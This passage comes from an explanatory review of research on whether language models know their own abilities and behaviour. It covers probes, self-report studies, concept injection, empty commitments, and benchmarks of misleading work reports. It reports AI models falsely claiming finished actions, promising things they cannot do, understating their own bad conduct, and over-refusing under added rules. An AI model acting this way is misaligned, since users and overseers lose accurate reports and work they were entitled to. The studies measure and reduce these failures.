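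The probe had an advantage in this comparison because it learned from thousands of marked answers, while the model had to state its confidence without seeing any of its own results. However, about 160 marked answers were enough for the probe to perform well, and a developer could collect that many in an afternoon.

On the school math problems, the probe scored no better than guessing for Llama 3.3 70B and at most 0.60 for any model. Success on a math problem depends on steps the model has yet to take, whereas success on a trivia question depends largely on whether the model has learned the fact. Training a probe on the kind of task it will predict helps. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on math and programming problems and reached an AUROC above 0.7 for most models. They also varied how long the 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model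 reasoned before answering.

| Reasoning effort | Math problems solved | AUROC of the linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 |

The probe became less useful as the model became more capable. This may be because more of the outcome depended on reasoning that hadn't happened yet. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest instead that the information is still there, but in a form that a linear formula can't extract. They base this on a more complex probe, which reached 0.76 at high effort. On a different set of math problems, though, the complex probe did worse than the linear one and deteriorated faster.

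Even a moderately good probe can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used theirs to send each problem to one of several models, and on one set of math problems they matched the best model's accuracy at up to 70% lower cost. A chatbot's developer could also use the probe's score to warn a user that a long attempt is likely to fail. Outside users can't run a probe themselves because it needs access to the model's activations, and these experiments don't show that the model can use the score when answering a question like "Can you fix this?"

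A high AUROC also doesn't show that the probe has found knowledge the model has about itself. In *No Answer Needed*, the outside predictor, which never saw the activations, beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, though it did much worse on most other subjects. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that activations reveal how hard a math problem is for human students much more clearly than how often the model itself will solve it. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that probes on a model's own activations predicted its weaknesses no better than probes on other models' activations. Such estimates may therefore not be about the particular model at all, a question the next section takes up.

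## Whether a model's account of itself is about that model

A model's description of itself can be correct without containing any self-specific knowledge, which is knowledge of how that model differs from other AI assistants. For example, a chatbot might warn a user that it sometimes invents references. The warning is useful and may well be true, but the chatbot needs no information about its own record to give it. Many chatbots have invented references, and a model trained on what people have written about this can repeat the warning in the first person.

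*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of a model that accurately calls itself "a transformer-based language model" (a transformer is the network design most such models share). The model says this because of its training, without inspecting its own structure. Lindsey therefore requires a self-report to be grounded as well as accurate, meaning that it would change if the thing it describes changed. By the same standard, "I can't set reminders" is grounded if the model checked its list of tools and would have said it could set them if the list had included a scheduler.

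Generic knowledge about chatbots is enough for someone who has never used one, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two of them. If one handles German tax law well and the other badly, and both say that they "may make mistakes on specialist legal questions", the user doesn't know which to ask.

### Asking about "you" and about AI agents in general

Researchers can test whether a model's self-description is specific to that model by comparing it with a prediction that contains no information about that model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) did this in *Strangers to Themselves* with twelve model entries and nine evaluations. Six entries are small or mid-sized models, and the other six are Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each run with and without reasoning. Most of the evaluations concern conduct, such as lying under pressure or breaking an airline's booking policy, and one concerns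 ability.

Each evaluation yields a set of rates. In the sycophancy evaluation, the model answers a multiple-choice question correctly, and the user then insists that another option is right. The researchers measure how often the model gives in for each academic or professional subject, and ask the model to predict that rate. Llama 3.3 70B predicted a rate of zero for every subject.

They score the predictions by correlation, which is 1 when predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the measured rates and 0 when the two are unrelated. If a model gives in 30% of the time on history, 50% on law and 70% on physics, then predictions of 10%, 30% and 50% have a correlation of 1, even though each is 20 points too low. Llama always predicted 0%, which they count as a correlation of 0.

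The control question asks how often capable AI agents in general would give in, rather than how often "you" would. The researchers also predicted each model's behavior without asking it anything, using either the other models' predictions about themselves or the other models' actual behavior. The table gives each predictor's average correlation with a model's measured behavior, across all nine evaluations and for the one on ability.

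| Source of the prediction | All nine | Ability only |
|---|---|---|
| The model on itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| The model on AI agents in general, from a description | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The model on itself, shown the exact test items | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The model on AI agents in general, shown the items | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Other models on themselves, shown the items (averaged) | 0.35 | 0.62 |
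| Other models' measured behavior (averaged) | 0.53 | 0.83 |

Plain self-report had almost no predictive value. Showing the model the exact items improved the forecasts considerably, but asking about AI agents in general then worked at least as well as asking about the model itself. The difference between 0.24 and 0.28 could easily be chance, so it doesn't show that the generic question is better. Still, asking about "you" had no detectable advantage, which counts against the model having knowledge specific to itself.

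The figure of 0.35 for other models' answers is high partly because it comes from averaging several models' predictions, which cancels out some of their individual errors. A fairer comparison checks each model's answers separately against every model's behavior. On average, the answers correlated at 0.27 with the behavior of the model that gave them and at 0.25 with the behavior of the others.

Blandfort and Pawar tested whether a model asked about AI agents in general might imagine itself in the situation, which would put self-knowledge in the generic answer too. They rewrote the questions for the six smaller models so that "you" appeared nowhere outside the test items. The correlation was 0.37 when the final question was about the model itself and 0.38 when it was about a typical AI assistant. Imagining itself in the situation also wouldn't explain why a model's answers fit other models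 nearly as well as they fit the model itself.

The answers may still contain a little knowledge specific to the model giving them. Models' predictions about themselves, made with the items in view, had a small correlation (0.12) with their own behavior after controlling for the other models' behavior. This could reflect self-knowledge, or just a reading of the items that the other models' behavior doesn't capture. The test also did not settle whether larger models describe themselves more accurately. The three leading models' plain self-reports were 0.02 better than the smaller models', with a 95% interval from −0.12 to +0.17, so a modest improvement remains possible. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models.

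### Which subjects a model finds hard

Of the nine evaluations, the one on ability is closest to what users ask about. Each model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each of 57 subjects. The final test covered 23 of those subjects, and the model had to predict its accuracy in each.

Other models' results predicted which subjects would be hard for a model far better (0.83) than the model's own forecast did, even when it was given the questions (0.43). But largely the same subjects were hard for all the models, so each model had almost nothing specific to itself to forecast. The result therefore doesn't show that models have no information about their own strengths.

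Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much there was. With only 20 questions per subject, one lucky guess moves a score by five points, so even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1. They calculate the highest correlation that this noise allows, *c*, and compare it with the correlation *r* achieved by the other models' average behavior. The share of the reliable variation that is specific to the model is then:

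1 − (*r* / *c*)²

If *r* is 0.6 and *c* is 0.8, for example, the share is 1 − 0.75² = 0.44. For the evaluation of ability it was about 0.04, so *r* / *c* was the square root of 0.96, or about 0.98. Someone who knew only how other models had done would reach 98% of the best possible correlation, and perfect self-knowledge could add only the last 2%. When "you" and "AI agents in general" do equally well on such a test, the result is very little evidence either way about whether models know themselves.

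The low score of 0.43 still shows that the models had not worked out which subjects are hard for AI models, which was nearly all they needed to know. Forecasting accuracy is difficult partly because a model has to anticipate its answer and also judge whether that answer is correct. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia can predict that it will answer "Sydney", but it will wrongly expect to be right.

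In an earlier round with the six smaller models, the researchers asked each one to predict the subject scores of all six by name. The models predicted their own scores no better than each other's, with average correlations of 0.16 for their own and 0.15 for the others'. Llama 3.3 70B's predictions for itself had a correlation of 0.07 with its actual scores, while the other five models' predictions for Llama had correlations of 0.29 to 0.50.

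### Evaluations on which models differ

A null result means more where models behave differently from one another, because self-knowledge could then improve predictions. In the airline evaluation, the model plays a booking agent whose customer keeps demanding something the airline's policy forbids. The self-specific share for breaking the policy was about 0.97. The self-directed question predicted this behavior better than the generic one, with a correlation of 0.11 compared with −0.09. It also better predicted how often the model would hand the customer over to a human, at 0.22 compared with 0.02.

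These leads are weak evidence of self-knowledge. Each correlation is based on only seven situations, and correlations from so few points vary widely by chance. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation, so even a model with accurate self-knowledge would have had to guess how the customer would behave.

The evaluation of demographic bias is a better test. It poses yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to grant a loan, and measures how much the model's rate of yes answers changes with the applicant's age, sex and race. The self-specific share was 0.76, the model had all the relevant information, and there were 33 comparisons to predict. The correlation was 0.26 whether the question was about "you" or about AI agents in general. Five of the twelve entries were excluded because their measured rates were too noisy, but this result is much harder to explain away than the one on exam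 subjects.

### Knowledge boundaries in AwarenessBench

Tests of whether a model knows the limits of its knowledge often lack such a control. In *AwarenessBench*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models, the newest from the GPT-5 generation, on 15 functions they group under "awareness", including recognising knowledge boundaries. To test this function, they have the model answer 453 very hard questions and, in a separate conversation, say "yes" or "no" to whether it could answer each one correctly. The model scores a point for each "yes" on a question it answered correctly and each "no" on a question it answered wrongly.

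A model can score well on this benchmark by knowing which exam is harder, without knowing anything about itself. The questions come from two exams, 198 from GPQA Diamond and 255 from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. Suppose a model answers 80% of the first set correctly and 20% of the second. If it says "yes" to every question that looks like GPQA and "no" to the rest, it will be right about itself 80% of the time. Another model that had never seen its answers could do equally well by the same rule, but the benchmark does not include that comparison.

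The benchmark's random baseline of 20.2% is also too easy to beat. A model that chose "yes" or "no" by coin toss would score 50% on average, however many questions it could answer. A model that got 30% of the questions right could score 70% by always outputting "no". A score above the baseline is therefore not enough to show that a model can distinguish the questions it can answer from those it can't.

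Li and colleagues also compared the models with 36 people in three groups, and report that the median model did much worse on self-awareness than even the lowest-scoring group. The self-awareness score in that comparison averaged two parts, knowing the boundaries of one's knowledge and recognising one's own writing. The researchers gave every person 100% on the second part because three people in a pilot had found it trivial. Someone who misjudged their knowledge on every question would therefore still have averaged 50%, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether people know their limits better than models do.

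The models did relatively well on a function called "minimal self", which was tested with questions such as whether the model needs three meals a day. Their average score was 62% of the way from chance to a perfect score, higher than on all but one of the other functions. The correct answers are the same for practically every chatbot, so a model can answer from a general idea of what AI systems are. This fits the pattern in Blandfort and Pawar's results.

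### The flattering bias

Asking a model about itself changes its answer, even if it doesn't make the answer more specific. On the six evaluations where a high rate means bad behavior, the models' plain self-reports averaged 15 percentage points lower than their predictions for AI agents in general. When the models could see the test items, the difference was nine points. On exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, the self-reports were higher than the predictions for AI agents in general. The table gives the average error in points for predictions made from a description. A minus sign means the prediction was too low.

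| What the models predicted | About themselves | About AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on exam questions | −8 | −15 |
| Using a forbidden tool under pressure | −42 | −35 |
| Lying under pressure | −34 | −19 |
| Handing a difficult customer to a human | −38 | −11 |
| Choosing a wrong answer that earns more points | −2 | +31 |

An airline that planned its staffing around the model's own forecast could have far too few staff. An error of −38 would mean, for example, that the model predicted it would pass 12 of 100 difficult customers to staff but actually passed on 50.

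The bias seems to depend on how bad the behavior sounds. Before the final test, the researchers tried adding a full description of how they measured each behavior. In the evaluation about earning points with wrong answers, one Gemini model's average prediction fell from 75% to zero once the description made clear what the behavior was.

Asking about AI agents in general does not reliably make predictions more accurate. It removed much of the average understatement, but it could also produce a large error in the other direction, as the last row of the table shows. The average error, ignoring its sign, was 27 points for the generic predictions and 25 for the self-reports. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing the final results, so it deserves somewhat less weight than the comparisons they had planned.

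Self-flattery probably accounts for only a small part of models' overconfidence about their abilities. When the models could see the exam questions, they overestimated their own accuracy by seven points and that of AI agents in general by five. Most of the error therefore came from misjudging AI in general or the difficulty of the questions. The same may be true of the overconfidence on coding tasks in the previous section, but nobody asked those models about AI agents in general.

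### Predicting one's own next answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found a task on which models do have an advantage in predicting themselves. They asked a model about a property of the answer it would give to a prompt. For example, if a model would continue the list "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Togo" and was asked for the second character of its answer, it had to say "o" without first writing out "Togo" or any reasoning.

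Models were poor at predicting their own behavior until the researchers trained them to do it. After training on 30,000 examples of its own behavior, Llama 3.1 70B was right 48.5% of the time on sets of prompts it had not trained on, up from 26.4%. The researchers then trained GPT-4o, a generally stronger model, on the same number of examples of the trained Llama's behavior, and it predicted Llama's answers correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also had an advantage in predicting itself, with 49.4% correct compared with Llama's 36.6%. Because each model predicted itself better than the other model did, the result can't be due to one of them simply being better at the task.

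Another experiment tested whether the models had only memorized facts about themselves. The researchers took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict itself and fine-tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it new examples of questions about itself. This changed how it answered other prompts too. On prompts where its behavior had changed, its predictions matched the new behavior 35.4% of the time and the old behavior 21.7%. If it had only memorized facts about itself, its predictions would have continued to match the old behavior.

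Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates itself: it starts to compute its answer to the prompt, then identifies the second character without writing the answer down. Another model can't do this because it would compute a different answer. The comparison is slightly looser than their definition of introspection, which requires the second model to have the first one's training data. GPT-4o had only examples of Llama's answers, which the researchers assumed were about as useful.

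Self-simulation would also explain where the advantage disappears. The models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when they predicted the main character's name in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. Stories and reviews are too long to work out internally before writing anything. Models also had no advantage at predicting their own sycophancy. After training, Llama correctly predicted whether it would change its answer under pressure 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o correctly predicted this about Llama 76.5% of the time.

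The researchers acknowledge that the task has no practical use yet. Anyone who wants to know how a model will continue a list of countries can just ask it to continue the list.

### Reporting an injected concept

Lindsey tested grounding directly by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its report changed. To represent a concept such as "dust", he recorded the model's activations when someone asked it about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought into its network, added the difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed anything.

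At the best injection strength and position in the network, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. A report counted only if it came before any mention of the concept, so the model could not have inferred the injection from its own output. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. The injections also didn't make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, which rules out a general bias toward agreement.

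The other 80% of trials failed in various ways. With "ocean" injected, the model once replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The concept had clearly affected what it wrote, but its report on itself was false. Successful reports often added details that the experiment could not confirm, such as how the thought felt. When the researchers didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had noticed the concept.

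Lindsey concludes that models have some ability to report on their internal states, but that it is highly unreliable, and he stresses that injection puts a model in a situation that never arises in ordinary use. The experiment concerns a state that exists while the model is replying. Skill at tax law is not such a state, so a model that could report every internal state it has during a reply might still be unable to report how often it gets tax questions wrong.

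### How the results fit together

The three studies conflict less than they seem to. Binder and colleagues asked models about one short answer to one prompt, which a model can partly compute while reading the question. Blandfort and Pawar asked mostly about rates over many prompts or long conversations. Both studies covered sycophancy, and neither found that a model predicted its own sycophancy better than other models did.

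Blandfort and Pawar also repeated Binder and colleagues' training on four newer models, but they report only the gains from training, not whether a model predicts its own behavior better than another model does. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy at predicting properties of its next answer rose from 45.8% to 73.6%. The correlation between its plain self-reports and its measured behavior barely changed, from 0.18 to 0.19, so learning to predict a single answer apparently did not teach the model how it tends to behave.

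They suggest a reason, which they label as interpretation. While a model processes a prompt, its activations already contain information about the answer it is about to give, so training only has to teach it to report that information. A rate over hundreds of prompts is not present in its activations on any single prompt. To report the rate, the model would have to simulate many cases and count the results, or have learned the rate as a fact. A probe of the kind described in the previous section could test this by looking for the rate in the activations. Blandfort and Pawar worked only from what the models wrote, so they can't tell whether the information was missing or the models failed to express it.

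Questions about ability fall between the two. When asked "Can you answer this trivia question?", a model with several competing candidates for the short answer could in principle report doubt. When asked "Can you fix this bug?", it has no single answer to check. The probes in the previous section likewise did better on trivia than on math word problems.

A developer can also give a model the missing record of its past results. When Blandfort and Pawar showed models their own measured results for other situations in the same evaluation, the average correlation rose from 0.04 to 0.19. But Claude Sonnet 4 reached 0.28 when given the same records, which were about other models. In a further check, each of the six smaller models was no better at predicting its own behavior from its own record than at predicting another model's behavior from that model's record. Training a model on its record is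 less dependable, because the training also changes the behavior the record describes. A log that the system can consult avoids that problem, and would let a chatbot answer "How often do you get tax questions wrong?" with its own measured error rate.

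## Promises and reports of actions the system cannot perform

A system can misdescribe its abilities even when nobody asks about them. If a chatbot without a scheduler answers a request for a rent reminder with "Sure, I'll remind you at 9 am", the reply falsely implies that the chatbot can set reminders and will be running at 9 am.

Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, call such a reply an empty commitment, meaning a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the deployment can carry out. A turn is everything the system does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user, including any tool calls. Because an empty commitment is impossible to keep from the moment the model makes it, anyone who knows the deployment can detect it from the reply alone, whereas most broken promises come to light only when the promiser fails to act.

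The user can end up with the same false belief in other ways. In a false action claim, the model reports the action as finished ("Done! Reminder set for 9 am") although no tool call performed it. If the deployment does include a scheduler, the model may promise the reminder but never call the scheduler, so no reminder arrives at 9 am. Tang and colleagues call that promise "unanchored".

### Checking a single reply

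Tang and colleagues built a checker that detects all of these failures. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads the turn and extracts every promise about the future, without seeing what the deployment can do. For "I'll remind you at 9 am", it records that the system itself is to act, that the trigger is a time, and that the system must run later and reach the user.
2. Ordinary code compares these requirements with the deployment: its tools, and whether it can act after the turn, schedule actions, remember earlier conversations and pass work to people. If nothing in the deployment can meet the requirements, the promise is empty. (A language model decides cases the rules don't cover.)
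3. If the promise is possible but depends on a tool, the code looks for a call to a suitable tool in the same turn.
4. A language model answers five yes-or-no questions about the reply, such as whether it claims a completed action that no tool call performed, and whether it declines the request. Code then combines everything into one verdict.

The table shows the verdicts for the rent reminder.

| Reply | Is there a scheduler? | Tool call | Verdict |
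|---|---|---|---|
| "I'll remind you at 9 am" | No | None | Empty commitment |
| "I'll remind you at 9 am" | Yes | None | Unanchored promise |
| "I'll remind you at 9 am" | Yes | Creates a reminder | Acceptable |
| "Done! Reminder set for 9 am" | Yes | None | False action claim |
| "I can't act after this chat ends; set a phone alarm" | No | None | Acceptable |
| "I can't set reminders" | Yes | None | Over-refusal |

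A promise can be empty for reasons other than timing. "I'll email you the summary" is empty if the system has no email tool, and "A colleague will call you back" is empty if the system can't pass the request on. The checker ignores promises that depend on the user's next message, such as "Once you send the lease, I'll find the due date", because the system will run again when the message arrives. It also ignores "I can help you set reminders", because this describes an ability rather than a promise, so a chatbot without a scheduler could make that false statement and still pass.

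The checker also doesn't compare the details of a tool call with the promise. If the model promises a reminder for 9 am but sets it for 9 pm, the checker still accepts the promise.

### Offering to watch for a change

By the early 1980s, researchers were working on systems that promise later action. *Natural Language Interaction with Dynamic Knowledge Bases* (Mays et al., 1981) discusses systems that answer a question about changing data by offering to monitor it for relevant changes. For example, if a landlord asks whether the rent has arrived, the system might reply that it hasn't and offer to report when it does.

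*Monitors as Responses to Questions* (Mays, 1982) considers when a system is competent to offer to watch for a change the user is waiting for. It uses temporal logic, a formal language for reasoning about what is true at different times, to work out whether that change could ever happen, given the current state and the changes that are possible. Suppose a payment marked "pending" can become "received" or "cancelled", and a cancelled payment never changes again. An offer to tell the user when the payment is received makes sense while it is pending, but not after it has been cancelled, because it can no longer be received.

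The rules that Tang and colleagues use require a system that says "I'll tell you when the rent arrives" to have some way to watch for the payment and notify the landlord. They don't require that the payment can still arrive, although a reliable offer depends on both conditions.

### How often models make such promises

To measure how often models fail in this way, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests that invite a promise. The requests ask for reminders, monitoring, a callback from a person, a document to be delivered later, or something to be remembered for the next conversation. Tang and colleagues gave each request to four open models of 8 to 14 billion parameters (Gemma 4, Llama 3.1, Qwen3.5 and Ministral 3) in five deployments. In each deployment, the models played both a general assistant and a customer-support agent, with and without a short statement of what the deployment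 could do. This produced 23,440 replies.

The table gives the share of replies that contain an empty commitment, a false action claim or an unanchored promise. The results are for the general assistant without the statement.

| Deployment | Failed replies, four small models |
|---|---|
| No tools | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
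| The same, plus tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

Without tools, the models promised an action they could not perform in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have performed one in 8.7%. Failure rates ranged from 35.5% for Qwen to 59.7% for Ministral. In another 41.2% of replies, the models correctly declined or told users how to get the result themselves.

The overall failure rate is higher than a user who mostly wants reminders would encounter, because of the mix of requests in the set. Tang and colleagues wrote 153 of the 293 requests from templates, largely because the existing collections had few requests about memory or later delivery. When the models had no tools, they failed on 52% of the template requests across both roles, compared with 26% of requests from a set of voice-assistant commands and 12% of those from customer support. Subject matter explains much of this gap. The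 models failed on 82% of memory requests, where "I'll remember that" is an easy reply, and on 28% of reminder requests, none of which came from a template.

The checker also makes mistakes. Two annotators labeled 300 of the replies without seeing its verdicts. It caught 92% of the failures they identified, but only 69% of the replies it flagged were failures in their judgement. The most common disagreement was over replies that the checker labeled empty but in which the annotators thought the model was declining or asking a question. Even if all such disagreements are false alarms, the failure rate with no tools is at least 31.5%.

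Such promises used to be rare in ordinary chat. Tang and colleagues ran the checker on 49,368 replies by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023 and 2024, when those chatbots had no tools. It flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies. People confirmed only 7 of the 49 flagged replies they examined, which reduces the estimate to about 0.4 per 1,000. Many of the false alarms were promises inside stories or emails that users had asked the model to write. Users at that time seldom asked a chatbot to do anything later. The benchmark measures how a model responds to such requests, so a product's actual failure rate will also depend on how many it receives.

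As customer-support agents with no tools, the models failed less often (30.6%) than as general assistants, but more of their promises were on behalf of other people (27.3%, compared with 1.3%). Developers who build a support agent should therefore make sure that it can open a ticket.

### The results for GPT-6.1 Sol

Tang and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol separately on the same requests. With no tools and no statement about the deployment, it failed in 4.4% of replies, about a tenth of the small models' rate. The checker found no false action claims in its 5,860 replies.

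GPT-6.1 Sol also served as the checker's judge, so it labeled its own replies, and the human annotators checked only the small models' replies. It also ran with different settings, including a small amount of reasoning, which the researchers had turned off in the other models. These problems probably can't explain a difference as large as 45.9% versus 4.4%, but the finding of zero false action claims deserves more caution.

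When GPT-6.1 Sol had a scheduler, 34.8% of its replies used the tool to fulfil the request. Another 36.5% fell into a leftover category, mostly because the model first asked a question, such as what time the user wanted the reminder. Only 1.2% of its promises that needed a tool call lacked one. The test ended after one turn, so it does not show whether the model would have set the reminder once the user answered.

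Among the small models, those that promised actions more readily were sometimes also more likely to carry them out. Llama failed in half of its replies with no tools, but with a scheduler it backed 77% of its replies with a suitable call, compared with 45 to 49% for the others. Gemma and Qwen, which declined most often when they had no tools, also declined 9% and 15% of the requests they could have met with the scheduler. A developer who chooses a cautious model may therefore get one that does not use its tools when it should.

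### Three fixes and what they cost

Tang and colleagues tested three ways to reduce these failures in the small models:

- **Stating the facts.** They added a short paragraph to the instructions. With no tools, it tells the model that it runs only when the user sends a message, can't act between messages, doesn't remember past conversations and can't contact anyone.
- **Adding rules.** The instructions also tell the model what to do, for example to call the scheduler immediately for anything the user wants later, never to promise an action it has not scheduled, and to say plainly when no tool can do the job.
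- **Checking and rewriting.** The checker examines each finished reply. If it finds a failure, the same model rewrites the reply to remove the false promise or claim, explain what it can't do and suggest how the user could get the result. The rewrite can't add a tool call.

The table applies the reported changes to the original rates for the general assistant. Over-refusals can't occur in the deployment with no tools, because it can't carry out any of these requests.

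| Fix | Failures with no tools | Failures with a scheduler | Over-refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Stating the facts | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Adding rules | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Stating the facts nearly halved the failures when the models had no tools. The right reply in that deployment is to decline, which requires only information about the model's limits. With a scheduler, the right reply to most requests requires a tool call. The added paragraph mentions the scheduler, but Tang and colleagues point out that telling a model what it can't do between turns doesn't tell it to call the tool it has.

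Another possible reason is that there was little left to correct on the requests a scheduler can serve. With a scheduler and no fix, the models failed on only 3 to 6% of these. About two thirds of the failures were on memory requests, which a scheduler doesn't help with. The paragraph stating the facts reduced failures on memory requests from 62% to 50%, but slightly increased them on reminders, monitoring and later delivery. So it still helped somewhat with what remained impossible, which the overall figure doesn't show.

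Adding rules worked well when the system had no tools, but caused many over-refusals when it had a scheduler. The scheduler could serve 193 of the 293 requests. In one run through all 293, the rules would prevent about 13 failures and add about 17 over-refusals. That could still be worthwhile for reminders, because a user who is wrongly told "I can't set reminders" can set an alarm, while a user who relies on a false promise may pay the rent late. Rewriting would prevent about 37 failures and add only one or two over-refusals.

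Rewriting requires running the checker on every reply and generating a second reply whenever it finds a problem, which happened for 29% of replies across the five deployments. The results of rewriting may also look better than they are, because the same checker chose which replies to rewrite and scored the rewritten versions. Any failure it cannot detect would be missing from both counts.

Rewriting the reply also leaves the user without a reminder, even if the system has a scheduler. Returning the faulty reply to the model so it can make the missing call would be more useful, but Tang and colleagues did not test this.

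The unofficial copy of GPT-5.2 Thinking's instructions includes both a fact about background work and a rule against asking the user to wait. If these results carry over to larger models, the rule probably accounts for much of any reduction in promises the system cannot keep.

### Missing images and broken tools

Developers run their own tests of whether models admit that they couldn't do something, and publish the results in system cards, which are reports on a model's safety and behavior. In its 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI acknowledged that its earlier model o3 sometimes falsely claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks. The company suggested that models may learn this in training, when a grader that can make mistakes gives a high reward to an attempt that looks successful.

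To counter this, OpenAI gave the reasoning version of GPT-5 tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. Some coding tasks required network access that the model didn't have. In other tasks, OpenAI disabled a browsing tool, made it return errors, or removed an image that the user's question was about. OpenAI then compared the new model with o3.

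| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading replies on coding tasks | 47% | 17% |
| Misleading replies when the browsing tool was broken | 61% | 11% |
| Misleading replies about a missing image | 87% | 9% |
| Unanswerable questions the model declined to answer | 44% | 53% |

The improvement was large on the first three tests, which resemble the training tasks, but much smaller on the last one, a public benchmark of vague, faulty and unanswerable questions. Training a model to admit that an image is missing may therefore help less with other kinds of limits. In a sample representative of real conversations, an automated monitor flagged 4.8% of o3's replies and 2.1% of GPT-5's as deceptive, defined as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions.

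Anthropic tests for similar errors. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes two sets of 500 prompts. One set requires tools the model doesn't have, such as a database connection, and the other refers to attachments or other material the user never provided. Keeping the sets apart is useful because the user can supply a missing attachment but usually can't add a database connection.

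Newer models have continued to improve on such tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test using tasks that would normally require a web search, with the search tool unavailable. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool in its final message ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports, including claims of background work that wasn't happening, GPT-5.6 Sol gave misleading reports four times as often. OpenAI ran the tests without the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent this behavior.

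### Claims of finished work

A model can also report doing work that it could have done but didn't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a collection of files, such as a security audit of a billing service. Each model could process the text of all the files at once, and the tools worked. They also prompted each model to report how it had scoped its review.

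The researchers used a lenient standard, counting a file as looked at if the agent's tool results contained even one line that appeared in no other file. A language model then compared the final report with the list of files the agent had never looked at. The table gives results for five of the twelve models, each with 100 runs, and for all twelve.

| Model | Looked at every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention the gap | Claimed a complete review |
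|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 21% | 8% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

The models left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of the reports on those runs were misleading because they either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the unopened files. The share of misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. In 17.8% of the runs where the models did open every file, they read less than half of the lines.

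Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files to find out whether the gaps mattered. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of the defects, compared with 32% for agents that looked at every file. Agents that admitted the gap missed 77%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. The differences don't come only from how much the agents read, because the figures combine tasks of different difficulty, and agents admitted gaps more often on a task whose defects were especially hard to find.

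In another 1,200 runs with six of the models, the researchers either required or forbade the agent to share the work with other agents. Sharing the work led to more complete reviews. But when a review was still incomplete, 83 to 100% of the reports were misleading, depending on the model.

The record of which files these agents had opened was already in the text available to them, so telling them what their deployment could do would probably not help. Smyth and colleagues suggest that training rewards convincing reports without reliably checking that the work happened, but they did not test this. The three GPT-5.6 models came after OpenAI had begun rewarding admissions of failure, and they still gave misleading reports on 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. One possible reason is that OpenAI's training tasks were impossible, whereas these were long, and a model could learn to report that a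 tool is broken without learning to report that it stopped early.

The rates probably don't apply to most everyday tasks. Smyth and colleagues designed the collections of files to require thorough work, and simpler ones did not reliably produce the behavior. They also developed the tasks mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between companies' models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released new models, including GPT-6 Astra, which did better on OpenAI's own tests of misleading reports.

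Checking a report that a whole task is done is harder than checking whether an agent opened a file. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it examined, or 69.3%, overstated what the work had achieved. In one case, an agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the code and reported "Done". The request concerned a branch in a contributor's separate copy of the project, but the agent had uploaded the code to a new branch of the main project. A checker that only looked for an upload would have accepted the report. To detect the error, it would have to compare the upload's destination with the one in the request, just as it would have to compare times to detect a reminder set for 9 pm instead of 9 am.
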